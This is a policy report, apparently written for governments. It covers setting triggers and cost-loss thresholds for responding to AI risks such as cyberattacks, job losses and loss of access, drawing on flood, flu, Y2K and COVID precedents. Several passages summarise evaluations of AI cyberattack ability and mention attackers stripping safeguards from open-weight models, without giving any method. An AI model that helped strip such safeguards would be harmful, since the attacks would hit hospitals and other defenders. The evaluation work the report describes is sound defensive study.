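The Dutch researchers tested how soon a real trend would stand out from ordinary variation in the weather. In simulations with 4°C of warming by 2100, it took until between 2025 and 2035 for half of the runs to show a clear signal of worsening drought. AI can change faster than any such test could confirm a trend. For example, the best score on Epoch AI's test of reasoning about furniture assembly rose from 28 to 80 percent in ten months, according to its *Open-weight models*. Haasnoot and colleagues also warn that abrupt changes are less likely to give a signal at all.

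Counting backwards from the point of failure works at any speed of change, as does preparing on weak evidence and spending heavily on strong evidence, but faster change requires more frequent reviews. The Thames planners check their indicators every 5 years for a Barrier decision that takes 30 years to carry out, or six times within the lead time. For a program that takes 12 months, the same ratio means a check every two months. A government that reviewed AI once a year could miss the whole period in which acting would have helped.

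Governments also have no time to pass a law after the signal arrives. If they have six months to act usefully and parliament needs nine to approve a budget, the money has to be available beforehand. Thames planners, by contrast, can ask for money when the date comes, because a few months' delay hardly matters to a wall that takes a decade to build.

The flood programs also suggest that planners should allow for work taking longer than they estimate. On the Thames, the planning time for one set of upgrades at least doubled. If a ministry's experts say that protecting its hospitals will take 12 months, the ministry should check whether its plan still works if the job takes 18.

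### Company commitments

In 2023 and 2024, AI developers adopted a version of this idea called if-then commitments, in which a company promises to have stated safeguards in place if its model reaches a stated capability. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, credits METR, the British government, and the researchers Paul Christiano and Holden Karnofsky, among others, with developing the approach. Karnofsky gave the example of a model that could stand in for an expert adviser on making chemical or biological weapons. Its developer could release it only if determined users would reliably fail to get that advice from it. The developer would also have to store the model securely enough that terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it.

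Commitments triggered by AI capabilities were attractive because people who disagreed about whether dangerous AI was coming could agree on what to do if it came. Nearly all the major AI companies promised to write them. Transformer argued that the law should hold companies to these commitments, because competition would otherwise tempt them to cut corners. It also argued that waiting for a dangerous model and then spending 24 months on legislation might be too late, but that nobody yet knew enough to set the details in law.

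California's SB 1047 would have followed that approach, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. A narrower state law, SB 53, passed in 2025 and requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. This made part of a voluntary promise legally binding in California, but as of 2026 the companies still wrote their own thresholds and judged whether their models had crossed them. A company can be slow to notice that a model has crossed a threshold, as METR suspected Anthropic had been with its July models.

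A foreign government can't enforce any of these commitments. It can treat a company's announcement that a model has crossed a threshold as a free indicator, as long as it expects the announcement to come late.

### Laws that switch on by themselves

In *Adaptive AI Laws*, Penn State law professor Skladany proposes that legislators pass rules now that take effect automatically later. He gives the example of a law that raises unemployment benefits and taxes on the rich if job losses mount, paired with another that improves sick leave if jobs grow. Other rules would tighten as models became more capable. He thinks this would make politicians consider several futures in advance and let companies see which rules were coming. In his view, company commitments are not enough because they don't bind every developer and carry no penalties.

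The United States has had a law of this kind since 1970. It gives unemployed people extra weeks of benefits when a state's rate of insured unemployment reaches 5 percent and is at least 20 percent above its average in the same period of the previous two years. The extra weeks had started on time, but by late 2010 unemployment was still very high and no longer rising, so states risked losing them too early under the comparison with previous years. Congress then let states use the previous three years for the comparison.

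That example relies on statistics that governments had collected for decades. A law that names a specific AI benchmark is riskier, because the test may be useless in two years and only parliament could replace it. The law can instead name the ability that matters, such as breaking into a defended network unaided, and let a regulator choose the test by a published procedure.

### Computing power as a threshold

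The European Union and South Korea already have rules that apply to a model automatically once its training passes a set amount of computing. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train counts as posing a systemic risk unless the developer can show otherwise. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, sets a threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations, and adds conditions about how advanced the model is and how much it could affect people. This part of the EU's law works much as Skladany recommends, although he describes the law as static.

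The Korean threshold is the same number Schwab and colleagues use to define a frontier developer, so the safety duties can apply only to foreign companies until a Korean company reaches the frontier.

The computing power used in training is a useful indicator because a developer can calculate it before the model exists, so duties can begin before anyone uses the model. Unlike a benchmark score, it has no maximum. But training methods keep improving. If the computing needed for a given ability fell to a third each year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁵ in a little over two years, and would soon drop below the European threshold. Developers can also make a model more capable without adding much to the training total, by letting the finished model compute for longer on each question or by training a small model on a large one's answers.

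The Commission can change the threshold and classify a model below it as risky, but outsiders usually have to estimate how much computing a model took. For the invented country, a computing threshold is a reasonable way to decide which developers must file documents, but a poor way to decide when to protect a hospital, because that depends on what attackers can do.

### Measuring models the government did not build

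A ministry in the invented country would have to get most of its capability figures from abroad. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the American government's evaluator, CAISI, both publish tests of closed and open-weight models. Washington's voluntary review of new models for cyber risk does not cover open-weight models so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Neither AISI nor CAISI has to report to a foreign ministry by a particular date, so a trigger should name a second measuring body in case the usual one is late or stops publishing.

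The ability of open-weight models is the one capability indicator that the country can measure entirely by itself. Its testing unit could run the same set of simulated attacks on each new release within a couple of weeks.

Unreleased models are much harder to track. A government that isn't invited to test them has to rely on indirect signs, such as restricted release programs, independent evaluators working inside the companies, and warnings from countries with better information. In June 2026, the leaders of the Five Eyes alliance publicly warned that AI was only months from dramatically accelerating cyber threats, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). The warning included no figure that could serve as a threshold, but it was a good reason to start preparing.

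Benchmarks also become less useful as scores approach 100 percent, and developers can tune their models to the public ones. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, finds open-weight models four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones. The choice of test can therefore decide whether a trigger fires. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai said its GLM-5.3 had scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Epoch AI's broader index of cyber ability put the same model six to seven months behind the best closed models.

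A ministry can reduce the problem by keeping some test tasks secret, requiring agreement between two tests, and giving every threshold an expiry date. It can also define the threshold by comparison, for example "as good as Claude Mythos Preview at simulated attacks". A comparison stays useful longer than a percentage, and staff can apply it to a new test by running the old model on that test too.

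### Four kinds of indicator

| Indicator | Example | How early it moves | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Success in simulated cyberattacks | Months before the harm | Depends on foreign testers, and the tests wear out |
| Access | Whether a foreign supplier still answers requests | Hours, or not at all | Certain, but too late for anything except a prepared switch |
| Price | The cost of producing a working attack | Often months before the harm becomes common | Prices also change because of subsidies and chip shortages |
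| Labor market | Jobs in the companies most exposed to AI | After the harm begins | Recessions and exchange rates move it too |

Price deserves more attention than it usually gets, because a drop in the cost of an attack from $100,000 to $1,000 extends the threat from banks to town clinics. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 per attack. A ministry could record these costs every quarter by running its own tests on open-weight models.

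Labor statistics are more useful for confirming harm than for early warning. Suppose the invented country has 5 million workers, and foreign clients replace 50,000 of them with AI evenly over two years. That is about 2,100 jobs a month, or 0.04 percent of the workforce. If the monthly labor survey has a margin of error of 0.3 percentage points, it would take about seven months to detect the losses. Payroll records for the 200,000 exposed workers would show employment falling by about 1 percent a month, reaching the 3 percent threshold in about three months.

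Contract renewals would give an even earlier signal. If clients must give six months' notice, companies know about the losses six months before the jobs go. The labor ministry could ask the 50 largest exporters for their renewal rates each quarter and treat a fall as a weak signal, enough to start hiring teachers. It would have to agree to keep the rates confidential, because companies won't want competitors to learn that their clients are leaving.

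### How much warning open-weight models give

Dangerous abilities usually appear first in closed models, whose developers can monitor customers, block some requests and withdraw the model. Once an open-weight model has the same ability, attackers can run it on their own computers and remove its safeguards. Defenders can use the time between a closed model gaining the ability and an open-weight model matching it to prepare.

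In the summer of 2026, AISI measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones at cyberattacks. In its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 performed about as well on 70 short tasks as the best closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated break-in to a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI treats this second result as weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests. Through most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. AISI also cautions that open-weight models may not repeat the unusually large jump that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

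More general measures give shorter lags. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the frontier by an average of four months, or 8 points on its index of overall capability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind on December 3, 2026, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. The gap in ability can grow even when the lag in months doesn't. The best score on Epoch AI's index rose by an average of 14 points a year from September 2024. At that pace, gaining 8 points would take nearly seven months, so if the lag was only four, the frontier was probably moving faster than that average.

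The lag also depends on companies' release decisions. Z.ai first gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners, so defenders had extra time that nobody would have predicted from tests of the model's abilities.

### Working out whether a trigger fires in time

Suppose the invented country's hospitals need 12 months to separate their networks, install offline backups and train staff to work without computers. The ministry decides to start when a closed model first shows a dangerous ability. If open-weight models trail by 6 months, attackers have that ability 6 months after the trigger fires, and the hospitals are ready 12 months after it. They are unprotected for 6 months. In general:

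months late = months to measure + months to act − months of lag

| Estimate of the lag | Lag in months | Months late, if measurement is instant |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, overall capability, December 2026 | 3 | 9 |
| Epoch AI, overall capability, since January 2026 | 4 | 8 |
| AISI, cyber ability, summer 2026 | 4 to 7 | 5 to 8 |
| Epoch AI, cyber ability, October 2026 | 6 to 7 | 5 to 6 |
| *How far behind are open models*, private benchmarks | 8 to 10 | 2 to 4 |

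The program would be late under every estimate. Testing would add a month to each row, and an overrun like those in the Dutch water program could add many more. The estimates disagree about how late the program would be, but the ministry doesn't need to settle that before changing the trigger.

The ministry could gain time by setting the trigger at a lower level of ability, which closed models reach sooner. With a lag of 4 months and a month for testing, it would need another 9 months. If models gain 14 points a year on Epoch AI's general index, the threshold would have to be about 10 points below the dangerous level, or 21 points if that pace doubled. The lower the threshold, the more often the trigger will fire without the harm following.

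Splitting the program usually works better. Listing every hospital system, designing the separate networks, signing contracts and training staff might take 9 of the 12 months, but would use little of the money and wouldn't disrupt patient care. The ministry can do that part now, without waiting for a trigger. The remaining 3 months of installation, plus a month of testing, would fit within even the shortest of AISI's estimates.

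Waiting for a trigger makes no sense for the abilities that closed models showed in April 2026. With a lag of four to seven months, attackers would have gained those abilities between August and November. A 12-month program started on the day of the first announcement would not finish until April 2027. A speaker quoted by The Next Web said that hospitals cannot change tactics in a week, as ransomware crews do.

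AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders who have access to the best closed models. Defenders in the invented country may not have that access, as the June cut-off showed. They can still use the time to install updates and separate networks, but not to find flaws with the same tools that attackers will soon have. Some attackers won't wait for open-weight models, since governments may have their own models and criminals can get around a closed model's safeguards. The lag is therefore the most warning the country can expect, and it may get less.

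### Four model triggers

The table gives one trigger for each of four dangers. The figures are illustrative, and how high to set each threshold depends on how harmful a false alarm would be compared with a missed danger.

| Part | Cyber risk | Job losses | Loss of access | Slower progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Full break-ins to a simulated company network by the best open-weight model | Jobs in companies serving foreign clients | Answers to test requests from each model in the exposure register | Rise in the best score on Epoch AI's index over 12 months |
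| Threshold | 3 in 10 attempts | 3 percent fewer than a year earlier | 24 hours without normal service, or an official notice of withdrawal | Below 6 points, in two quarters running |
| Measuring body | The country's cyber agency, checked against AISI and CAISI | Tax office, monthly | State IT agency, every five minutes | Testing unit, using Epoch AI's figures and its own graded tasks |
| Action | Install separate networks and offline backups in hospitals | Open 10,000 retraining places | Switch to tested open-weight models | Postpone the data center's $800 million chip order |
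| Authority and money | Standing order of the health minister; $60 million from the reserve | Law passed in advance; $200 million from the reserve | Each IT manager may switch without asking; the substitutes are already in the budget | Finance minister, under a clause in the contract |
| Lead time | 3 months, after 9 months of preparation starting now | 4 months | 2 days for hospitals; 3 weeks for the cyber agency | 1 month |
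| Standing down | Networks stay separate; extra night staff leave after two quiet reviews | No new places once jobs have held steady for a year | 30 days of normal service, then return one system at a time | A rise above 10 points over 12 months |

The cyber trigger uses open-weight models because the country can test them itself, and because the best closed models had already passed this threshold in the July tests described earlier, while Kimi K3 had not. AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders, so a well-run network would be harder to attack. But hospital networks are often not well run, and nobody knows how quickly a model's success rate will rise from three in ten to nine in ten, so the 9 months of preparation can't wait.

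The job trigger applies whether or not AI caused the losses. Proving the cause could take years, and a bookkeeper who lost her job because of the exchange rate needs retraining just as much as one replaced by AI. Following the Dutch researchers' distinction, the government can start preparing when contract renewals fall and use the payroll figures to decide when to release the money.

A supplier can reduce access without cutting it off, for example by sending foreign customers' requests to a weaker model. The automatic check should therefore include a few hard questions with known answers, as well as a test that the service responds. The substitute also needs computers that can run it. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026). At one byte per parameter, loading it takes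 2.8 terabytes of memory, and serving doctors takes more. A smaller model would be cheaper to run, but Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware trail the frontier by up to a year.

The trigger for slower progress protects the country from spending too much. Japan's Fifth Generation project had no such protection when ordinary computers began to catch up. Six points a year is roughly how fast models without step-by-step reasoning improved on Epoch AI's index. The start and stop values differ so that small changes in the score don't repeatedly switch the order on and off.

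This trigger could easily give a false alarm. Epoch AI can score only the models it has access to, so if American companies kept their best models private, the index would flatten while AI continued to improve. Before the finance minister postpones anything, the testing unit should check what independent evaluators inside the companies report. If they describe continued progress, the flat index suggests that the best models are becoming harder to get, and the ministry should test its substitutes again.

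Several triggers can fire in the same month, as they might in the Shut Out scenario. The cyber and job triggers would together take $260 million from the reserve. The remaining $420 million would cover benefits for 50,000 unemployed people for about five months, so the law should specify which payment comes first.

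## Setting thresholds by the cost of acting too early or too late

The thresholds in the invented country's triggers, such as three successful break-ins in ten attempts, were placeholders. To set real ones, the ministry has to weigh false alarms, where a trigger fires but the harm does not follow, against missed alarms, where the harm follows but the trigger does not fire. How sensitive a trigger should be depends on how bad each error would be and how likely the harm is.

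### The cost-loss rule

The ministry has already tested each of its hedges by dividing its cost by the loss it would prevent. That test comes from the cost-loss rule, which meteorologists developed to help people decide when to act on a forecast. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on weather forecasting, traces the rule to work by Thompson in 1952 and Murphy in 1977.

Let C be the cost of a protective action, L the loss if the harm occurs and nobody has acted, A the part of that loss that the action prevents, and p the probability of the harm.

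- Acting costs C + p × (L − A) on average, because some of the loss remains.
- Doing nothing costs p × L on average.
- Acting is therefore cheaper when C is less than p × A, which means when p is greater than C ÷ A.

Suppose the invented country could spend $200 million protecting its hospitals, power grid and town councils against AI-assisted attacks. Suppose also that a wave of such attacks would cost $4 billion, and that the program would prevent 60 percent of that, or $2.4 billion. The program is then worth starting if the chance of the attacks is above 200/2,400, which is 8.3 percent, or about 1 in 12.

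The size of the disaster matters less than how much of it the program can prevent. If the same $200 million program prevented only 10 percent of the loss, the government should act only when the chance of disaster is above 50 percent.

### Comparing two triggers

A trigger lets the government wait for better information before spending the money. Suppose the ministry is choosing between two triggers for the program over the next three years. The early one fires at a low level of AI ability. It would catch 90 percent of real attack waves, but it would also fire in 40 percent of the cases where no attacks follow. The late one requires stronger evidence. It would catch 60 percent of real waves and fire in 10 percent of the cases where no attacks follow.

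If the chance of the attacks is 10 percent, the early trigger has these expected costs, in millions of dollars:

- Attacks come and the trigger has fired: 0.1 × 0.9 × (200 + 1,600) = 162
- Attacks come and the trigger has stayed silent: 0.1 × 0.1 × 4,000 = 40
- No attacks come but the trigger has fired: 0.9 × 0.4 × 200 = 72

The early trigger costs $274 million in total and the late one $286 million, so the early one is better. At a 5 percent chance, the early trigger costs $177 million and the late one $153 million, so the late one is better. The two cost the same at a chance of 8.3 percent.

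Two officials who read the same test results and dislike risk equally can therefore rationally want different triggers, because one puts the chance at 10 percent and the other at 5 percent.

The break-even point matches the program's own threshold only because the early trigger raises the catch rate and the false-alarm rate by 30 percentage points each. If it raised the catch rate by 20 points and the false-alarm rate by 40, the break-even point would rise to 15 percent. The value of any warning depends on how often it catches the event, how often it gives a false alarm, how common the event is and the ratio of cost to loss, as *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) shows for weather forecasts.

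The ministry could also use both triggers. Suppose the early alarm starts $40 million of contracts and training, and the late alarm releases the other $160 million. Suppose also that the late alarm never sounds without the early one, and that the contracts and training alone would prevent 20 percent of the loss.

| Expected cost, in millions of dollars | 5% chance of attacks | 8.3% chance | 10% chance |
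|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 200 | 333 | 400 |
| Start the whole program now | 280 | 333 | 360 |
| Early trigger | 177 | 242 | 274 |
| Late trigger | 153 | 242 | 286 |
| Two-stage trigger | 153 | 234 | 274 |

On these figures, the two-stage trigger does as well as the better single trigger at 5 and 10 percent and outperforms both single triggers between those values, so the two officials no longer have a reason to disagree.

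A trigger can be worth using even if most of its alarms are false. At a 10 percent chance of attacks, the early trigger would fire in 45 cases out of 100, and attacks would follow in only 9 of those 45. Four in five alarms would be false, but the trigger would still save the country $126 million on average compared with doing nothing. Officials should explain this before the first false alarm, because an explanation given afterwards will sound like an excuse.

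A warning can also be worse than none. *Beyond Mean Solar Wind Conditions* (2026), a study of forecasts of disturbances in the Earth's magnetic field, uses a measure that turns negative when users would do better to ignore the forecast and rely on how often the event usually happens. In the example, the early trigger becomes worse than no warning when the chance of attacks falls below about 4 percent.

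### The 2009 flu pandemic

In July 2007, two years before swine flu appeared, the British government signed contracts with GlaxoSmithKline and Baxter for a share of their pandemic vaccine production. The trigger was a World Health Organization (WHO) declaration of Phase 6, the highest level of pandemic alert. *The 2009 Influenza Pandemic* (Hine, 2010), an independent review for ministers, found a real risk that Britain could not have obtained enough vaccine without such contracts.

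WHO declared Phase 6 for swine flu on June 11, 2009. The phases measured how widely a virus had spread. WHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2011), the report of an outside review committee, criticized the lack of a consistent, measurable description of severity. Planners had prepared mainly for bird flu, which killed about 60 percent of people with confirmed infections, but most people who caught swine flu never needed hospital care.

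Britain's chief medical officer had warned that swine flu could kill as many as 65,000 people, according to The Independent's *Swine flu plan cost £1.2bn but report praises response*. By March 2010 it had killed 457. The government had spent £655 million on preparing for a pandemic and £587 million on responding to this one. England was left with more than 20 million unused vaccine doses, as The Independent's *Swine flu outbreak cost UK £1.2bn* reported. Baxter had accepted a clause that let the government stop buying, but GlaxoSmithKline had refused one.

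The trigger broke the cost-loss rule, which requires the probability and the loss to describe the same event. By June 2009 a pandemic was certain, but only a severe pandemic would have justified buying vaccine for everyone, and that was still only a possibility. Hine also found that the planners' "reasonable worst case" combined a bad value for every factor, which made the whole scenario increasingly unlikely. Using the loss from such a scenario makes the threshold too low unless the probability is for that same scenario.

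Still, the purchase may have been reasonable. WHO's committee argues that critics should judge decisions by what people knew at the time. Of 899 patients in Mexican hospitals that spring, 58 became critically ill, and 41 percent of those died.

A rough calculation needs an estimate of how many deaths the vaccine could prevent. Borse, Shrestha and colleagues (2013), in *Effects of Vaccine Program against Pandemic Influenza A(H1N1) Virus, United States, 2009–2010*, estimated that vaccination prevented 200 to 500 deaths in the United States, where 12,500 people died, or about 2 to 4 percent of the deaths that would otherwise have happened. If the British vaccine had prevented 3 percent of 65,000 deaths, and ministers valued each life saved at £2 million, the benefit would have been £3.9 billion. Britain spent £505 million on vaccines and other drugs during the response, so the spending would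 have been worthwhile if the chance of such a severe pandemic was above 13 percent.

That was a high threshold for a worst case, although the other drugs would have saved lives too. Vaccine takes four to six months to make after scientists isolate the virus, and British vaccinations began only on October 21. If the doses had come early enough to prevent 10 percent of the deaths, the threshold would have fallen to about 4 percent.

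Hine praised the response as proportionate, but recommended more flexible triggers and contracts that let the government change the quantity. Buyers may not get such terms in a crisis. In 2009, European governments struggling to find enough vaccine accepted unfavorable contracts, according to *Transparency in Negotiation of European Union With Big Pharma on COVID-19 Vaccines*. The invented country would have the same problem if it tried to reserve computing power after a cut-off began.

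### The Y2K bug

Many older computer programs stored years as two digits, so engineers feared that the programs would fail when 1999 became 2000. The US Commerce Department estimated that American governments and companies spent about $100 billion on the problem, roughly 1 percent of a year's GDP. Italy, Russia and South Korea did much less. There were few serious failures anywhere in the new year, although some were harmful. A hospital computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women.

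The comparison only partly supports critics who concluded that the heavy spenders had wasted most of their money. Russia depended less on computers than the United States did, and countries that started late could use software that American suppliers had already repaired. But Italy and South Korea had modern banks and telephone networks, so some of the American spending was probably unnecessary.

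Governments should apply the cost-loss rule to each part of a program separately. For the invented country, 1 percent of GDP is $5 billion. Suppose that spending $1 billion of this to check the most critical systems prevents a $20 billion loss. That part is worth doing if the chance of failure is above 5 percent. If checking everything else costs the other $4 billion and prevents a further $8 billion loss, it is worth doing only above 50 percent. A single threshold for the whole program would be about 18 percent, which is too high for the first part and too low for the second. It may be cheaper to repair less important systems after they fail.

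A small country can also wait for others to do some of the work, as the late starters did with Y2K. Foreign developers will find and fix many of the flaws in the software the invented country uses, but they will not install the fixes in its hospitals.

### COVID-19

The British government made the opposite error in March 2020. It introduced voluntary restrictions on March 16 and a mandatory lockdown on March 23. Modeling suggests that a lockdown one week earlier would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by July, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*. Infections that double every three or four days roughly quadruple in a week.

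The extra week of lockdown would have cost just under £11 billion if it had cut Britain's output that week by a quarter. At £2 million a life, the 23,000 deaths represent a loss of £46 billion, so locking down a week earlier was worthwhile if the epidemic had more than a 23 percent chance of growing as modeled. Since many of the victims were old, some economists would use a lower value per life. Halving it raises the threshold to 46 percent. The Inquiry found it was clear by March 13 that there were several times more cases than officials had estimated, so the chance was probably above either threshold.

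The true cost of acting early may have been even lower, because the Inquiry thinks earlier restrictions could have made the mandatory lockdown shorter or unnecessary. But many people had started staying at home before the order, so its separate effect is hard to measure.

Comparisons between countries support the same conclusion for the first wave. Denmark announced its lockdown on March 11, before its first death. By the end of June it had lost about 100 people per million, against about 500 in Sweden, which imposed much lighter restrictions, and about 600 in Britain. Denmark also had fewer early infections than London, so timing doesn't explain the whole difference. Sweden did better later, and by several estimates its total excess deaths from 2020 to 2022 were among the lowest in Europe.

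The four nations of the United Kingdom are a closer comparison because they received similar advice. In autumn 2020, Scotland quickly introduced strict local measures, and the Inquiry found that its cases grew more gradually and it avoided a nationwide lockdown. Advisers told the Welsh government on October 5 that it needed more restrictions, but its two-week lockdown began only on October 23. England had weak restrictions until its second national lockdown on November 5.

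### Agreeing in advance how often to act in vain

Aid agencies traditionally had to wait for a disaster before they could spend money on it. Under an approach called anticipatory action, a forecast triggers funding for agreed measures before the disaster strikes. Agencies that use this approach have to decide how often they will accept acting in vain, meaning the disaster doesn't come.

*Action-based flood forecasting for triggering humanitarian action* (Coughlan de Perez, van den Hurk and colleagues, 2016) describes how the Uganda Red Cross set thresholds for acting on flood forecasts. Disaster managers considered the costs of acting successfully, failing to act and acting in vain, first alone and then as a group. They then said how many times out of ten they would accept acting in vain for each measure. They would accept it about half the time for handing out water containers and purification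 tablets, digging drainage trenches, and moving food to higher ground.

Under the cost-loss rule, someone who accepts acting in vain half the time must believe that the action prevents losses at least twice its cost. The managers dropped evacuation from the plan because about a quarter of them would not accept evacuating in vain at all. Taken literally, that means a threshold of 100 percent, which no forecast can reach. They worried about the political and reputational damage from moving people for nothing, which can be large enough to rule out an action that might save lives.

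The Red Cross also counted false alarms differently from forecasters. Purification tablets protect a family for about 30 days, so a flood that came five days after the predicted date still counted as a success. The invented country should also take into account how long its protections last. A hospital with a separate network is safer for years, so an alarm followed by an attack eighteen months later should not count as false.

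The Ugandan trigger fired for the first time in November 2015, and the region later reported flooding. By 2024, agencies had $248 million of such funding agreed in advance, according to Anticipation Hub's *An approach that works* (2025). The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization calculated that its measures before the 2023–2024 El Niño, a natural warming of the Pacific that disrupts weather worldwide, returned $1.36 to $2.98 for every dollar spent, depending on the country.

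Those returns imply very different thresholds. If the benefits came only in a disaster, a measure returning $2.98 per dollar would be worth taking above a 34 percent chance of disaster, and one returning $1.36 only above 74 percent. If the disaster failed to arrive half the time, only the first measure would be worth taking. But some of the benefits, such as better seeds and training, might arrive in a good year too, which would lower both thresholds. The returns may also be too high, because the agency evaluated its own work using household surveys.

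In *Anticipatory action*, Chaves-Gonzalez, Milano and colleagues (2022) at the UN's humanitarian coordination office recommend limiting the losses from false alarms by releasing money in stages, confirming a forecast with observations, and choosing measures that help even if the disaster doesn't come. For sudden disasters, the office's emergency fund uses one trigger to start preparations and a second to release the rest of the money, much like the two-stage trigger in the table.

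### What the simple rule leaves out

The rule treats a sure cost of $200 million as equal to a 1 in 12 chance of losing $2.4 billion. That is reasonable for an insurer with thousands of similar risks, but a country may face an attack on all its hospitals only once, and money cannot bring back patients who die. If the ministry values the preventable loss at twice its financial amount, the threshold falls from 8.3 to 4.2 percent. Some actions are irreversible too, such as closing a hospital department whose staff then find other jobs.

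Suppose a false alarm makes hospitals less willing to cooperate, so that the next program prevents only 50 percent of the loss instead of 60. With a 10 percent chance of attacks and a trigger that catches 90 percent of them, this adds $36 million to the cost of each false alarm, bringing it to $236 million. The early trigger is then better only if the chance of attacks is above 9.7 percent.

How officials handle an alarm also affects trust. An online WHO document described pandemics as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness", although WHO's formal definition mentioned only spread. When WHO changed the document without notice, critics suspected that it had secretly altered the definition to help vaccine makers. The review committee found no evidence of commercial influence, but blamed WHO for feeding the suspicion.

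The cost of acting includes any harm the action itself causes. On March 18, 2020, the British government decided to close schools, in a rush and with little evidence that this would slow infections, according to *Children in the Covid-19 Inquiry*, a briefing by the children's rights organization CRAE. The Inquiry found that harm to vulnerable groups from the restrictions was foreseeable, but that governments had not considered it adequately. Separating hospital networks could delay test results and operations. If those delays did $50 million of harm, the program's total cost would be $250 million, and its threshold would be 10.4 percent.

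Officials may fear one error much more than the other, and so set thresholds that don't reflect the country's actual costs. Suppose a health minister would lose her job after an attack and therefore counts the preventable loss at three times its value. She would start the program at a 2.8 percent chance. A finance minister who expects to leave office before any attack, but would have to defend the spending next month, might count only a fifth of the loss and wait for a 42 percent chance.

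The political scientist Moshe Maor has studied how governments get the size of a response wrong. *Strategic Policy Overreaction as a Risky Policy Investment* defines policy over-reaction as policy that imposes costs on society without offsetting benefits. Those costs and benefits may be real or only perceived, so people can disagree about whether a policy was an over-reaction even after it ends.

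Maor (2012) argues in *Policy overreaction* that overconfidence can lead governments to do too much or act too soon, because many people trust their intuitions too much. Leaders also sometimes over-react or under-react on purpose, mostly when they are electorally vulnerable, Maor (2021) argues in *Deliberate disproportionate policy response*. They may want to follow public opinion or look well informed.

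Better calculations would help with the first cause but do little about the second. A leader who gains votes from a dramatic response will not hold back just because the calculated threshold is 8.3 percent. Publishing the threshold can still help, because the leader then has to explain why the government acted well below it or waited until far above it. A published threshold also protects an official who followed the rule but was unlucky.

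Acting on a false alarm can be the right decision. If the chance of attacks really was 20 percent, starting the program was justified even if no attacks came.

### When nobody knows the probabilities

The government can use this rule even when experts can't agree on a single probability, as long as they agree on a range, as with the data center. With the invented country's numbers, doing nothing is cheapest if the chance of attacks is below 1.5 percent. The late trigger is best between 1.5 and 8.3 percent, and the early trigger is best between 8.3 and 35 percent. Above 35 percent, starting the whole program now is best.

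Sometimes their estimates will fall in different ranges. Suppose one adviser puts the chance at 1 in 10 and the other at 1 in 500. The first wants the early trigger and the second wants to do nothing. If they settle on the late trigger, the first thinks the compromise costs $12 million compared with her preferred choice, and the second thinks it costs $17 million. If they did nothing, the first would think it cost $126 million. The late trigger is therefore a cheap compromise, even though the two estimates differ by a factor of 50. (A ministry that refused to use probabilities at all and chose by largest regret would start the program at once.)

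Nobody knows how often an AI trigger will be right. Flood forecasters can compare years of predictions with what rivers did, but there is no comparable record for attacks by AI. The percentages for the early and late triggers are guesses, and small changes in them can change which trigger is better. At a 10 percent chance of attacks, the early trigger loses its advantage if it fires needlessly in 47 percent of cases instead of 40. The case for having some trigger is much stronger, because the late one would still be better than doing nothing if it fired needlessly in 7 cases out of 10.

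The invented country can improve its guesses by recording every alarm and every miss. *MW-Nowcast* (2026), a paper on rain forecasting, gives a formula for scoring such a record. The score is the number of alarms times the cost of acting, plus the number of misses times the loss, all divided by the number of forecasts. If acting prevents only part of the loss, the formula should use only that part. Since big attacks should be rare, the country would learn faster by pooling its records with those of other governments.

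A ministry can start with very little data. The Ugandan team had one river gauge in the region and eight records of floods near one of its sites. It still chose a trigger, and estimated the chance that false alarms would exceed the rate managers had agreed to accept.

Where even that is impossible, an automatic trigger may be the wrong tool. Chaves-Gonzalez and colleagues report that the UN office decided against a formal flood trigger for South Sudan because it had no validated forecasts. The office still analyzed the data it had and started protective work in the areas most at risk before the rainy season.

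## How governments have revised their AI strategies

Few governments have put thresholds like these into their national AI strategies. Most strategies released or revised in 2025 and 2026 consist of targets and spending programs. Canada, Britain and the European Union published enough about their revisions to show what changed, what prompted it, how much money moved, and whether anything would make them change course again.

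### Canada

Canada announced two AI packages of almost the same size, two years apart. In April 2024 the government promised C$2 billion for computing power, C$200 million for start-ups, C$100 million to help businesses adopt AI, and C$50 million each for skills and a safety institute, according to Geist (2024). It also set aside C$5.1 million for a commissioner's office that a pending AI bill would have created, but Parliament never passed the bill.

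*Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Government of Canada, 2026), released on June 4 under a new prime minister, includes ten new funding items that total C$2.36 billion. Computing power makes up 30 percent of this package, down from 83 percent of the 2024 package, although the government is still spending the earlier computing money. About half of the new money helps companies adopt AI, turn research into products or raise capital.

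Canadian statistics support part of that shift. Only 12 percent of businesses used AI to produce goods or services in the year to mid-2025. Of those that didn't, 78 percent could not see how it would help them, so they probably need advice on using AI more than they need a supercomputer.

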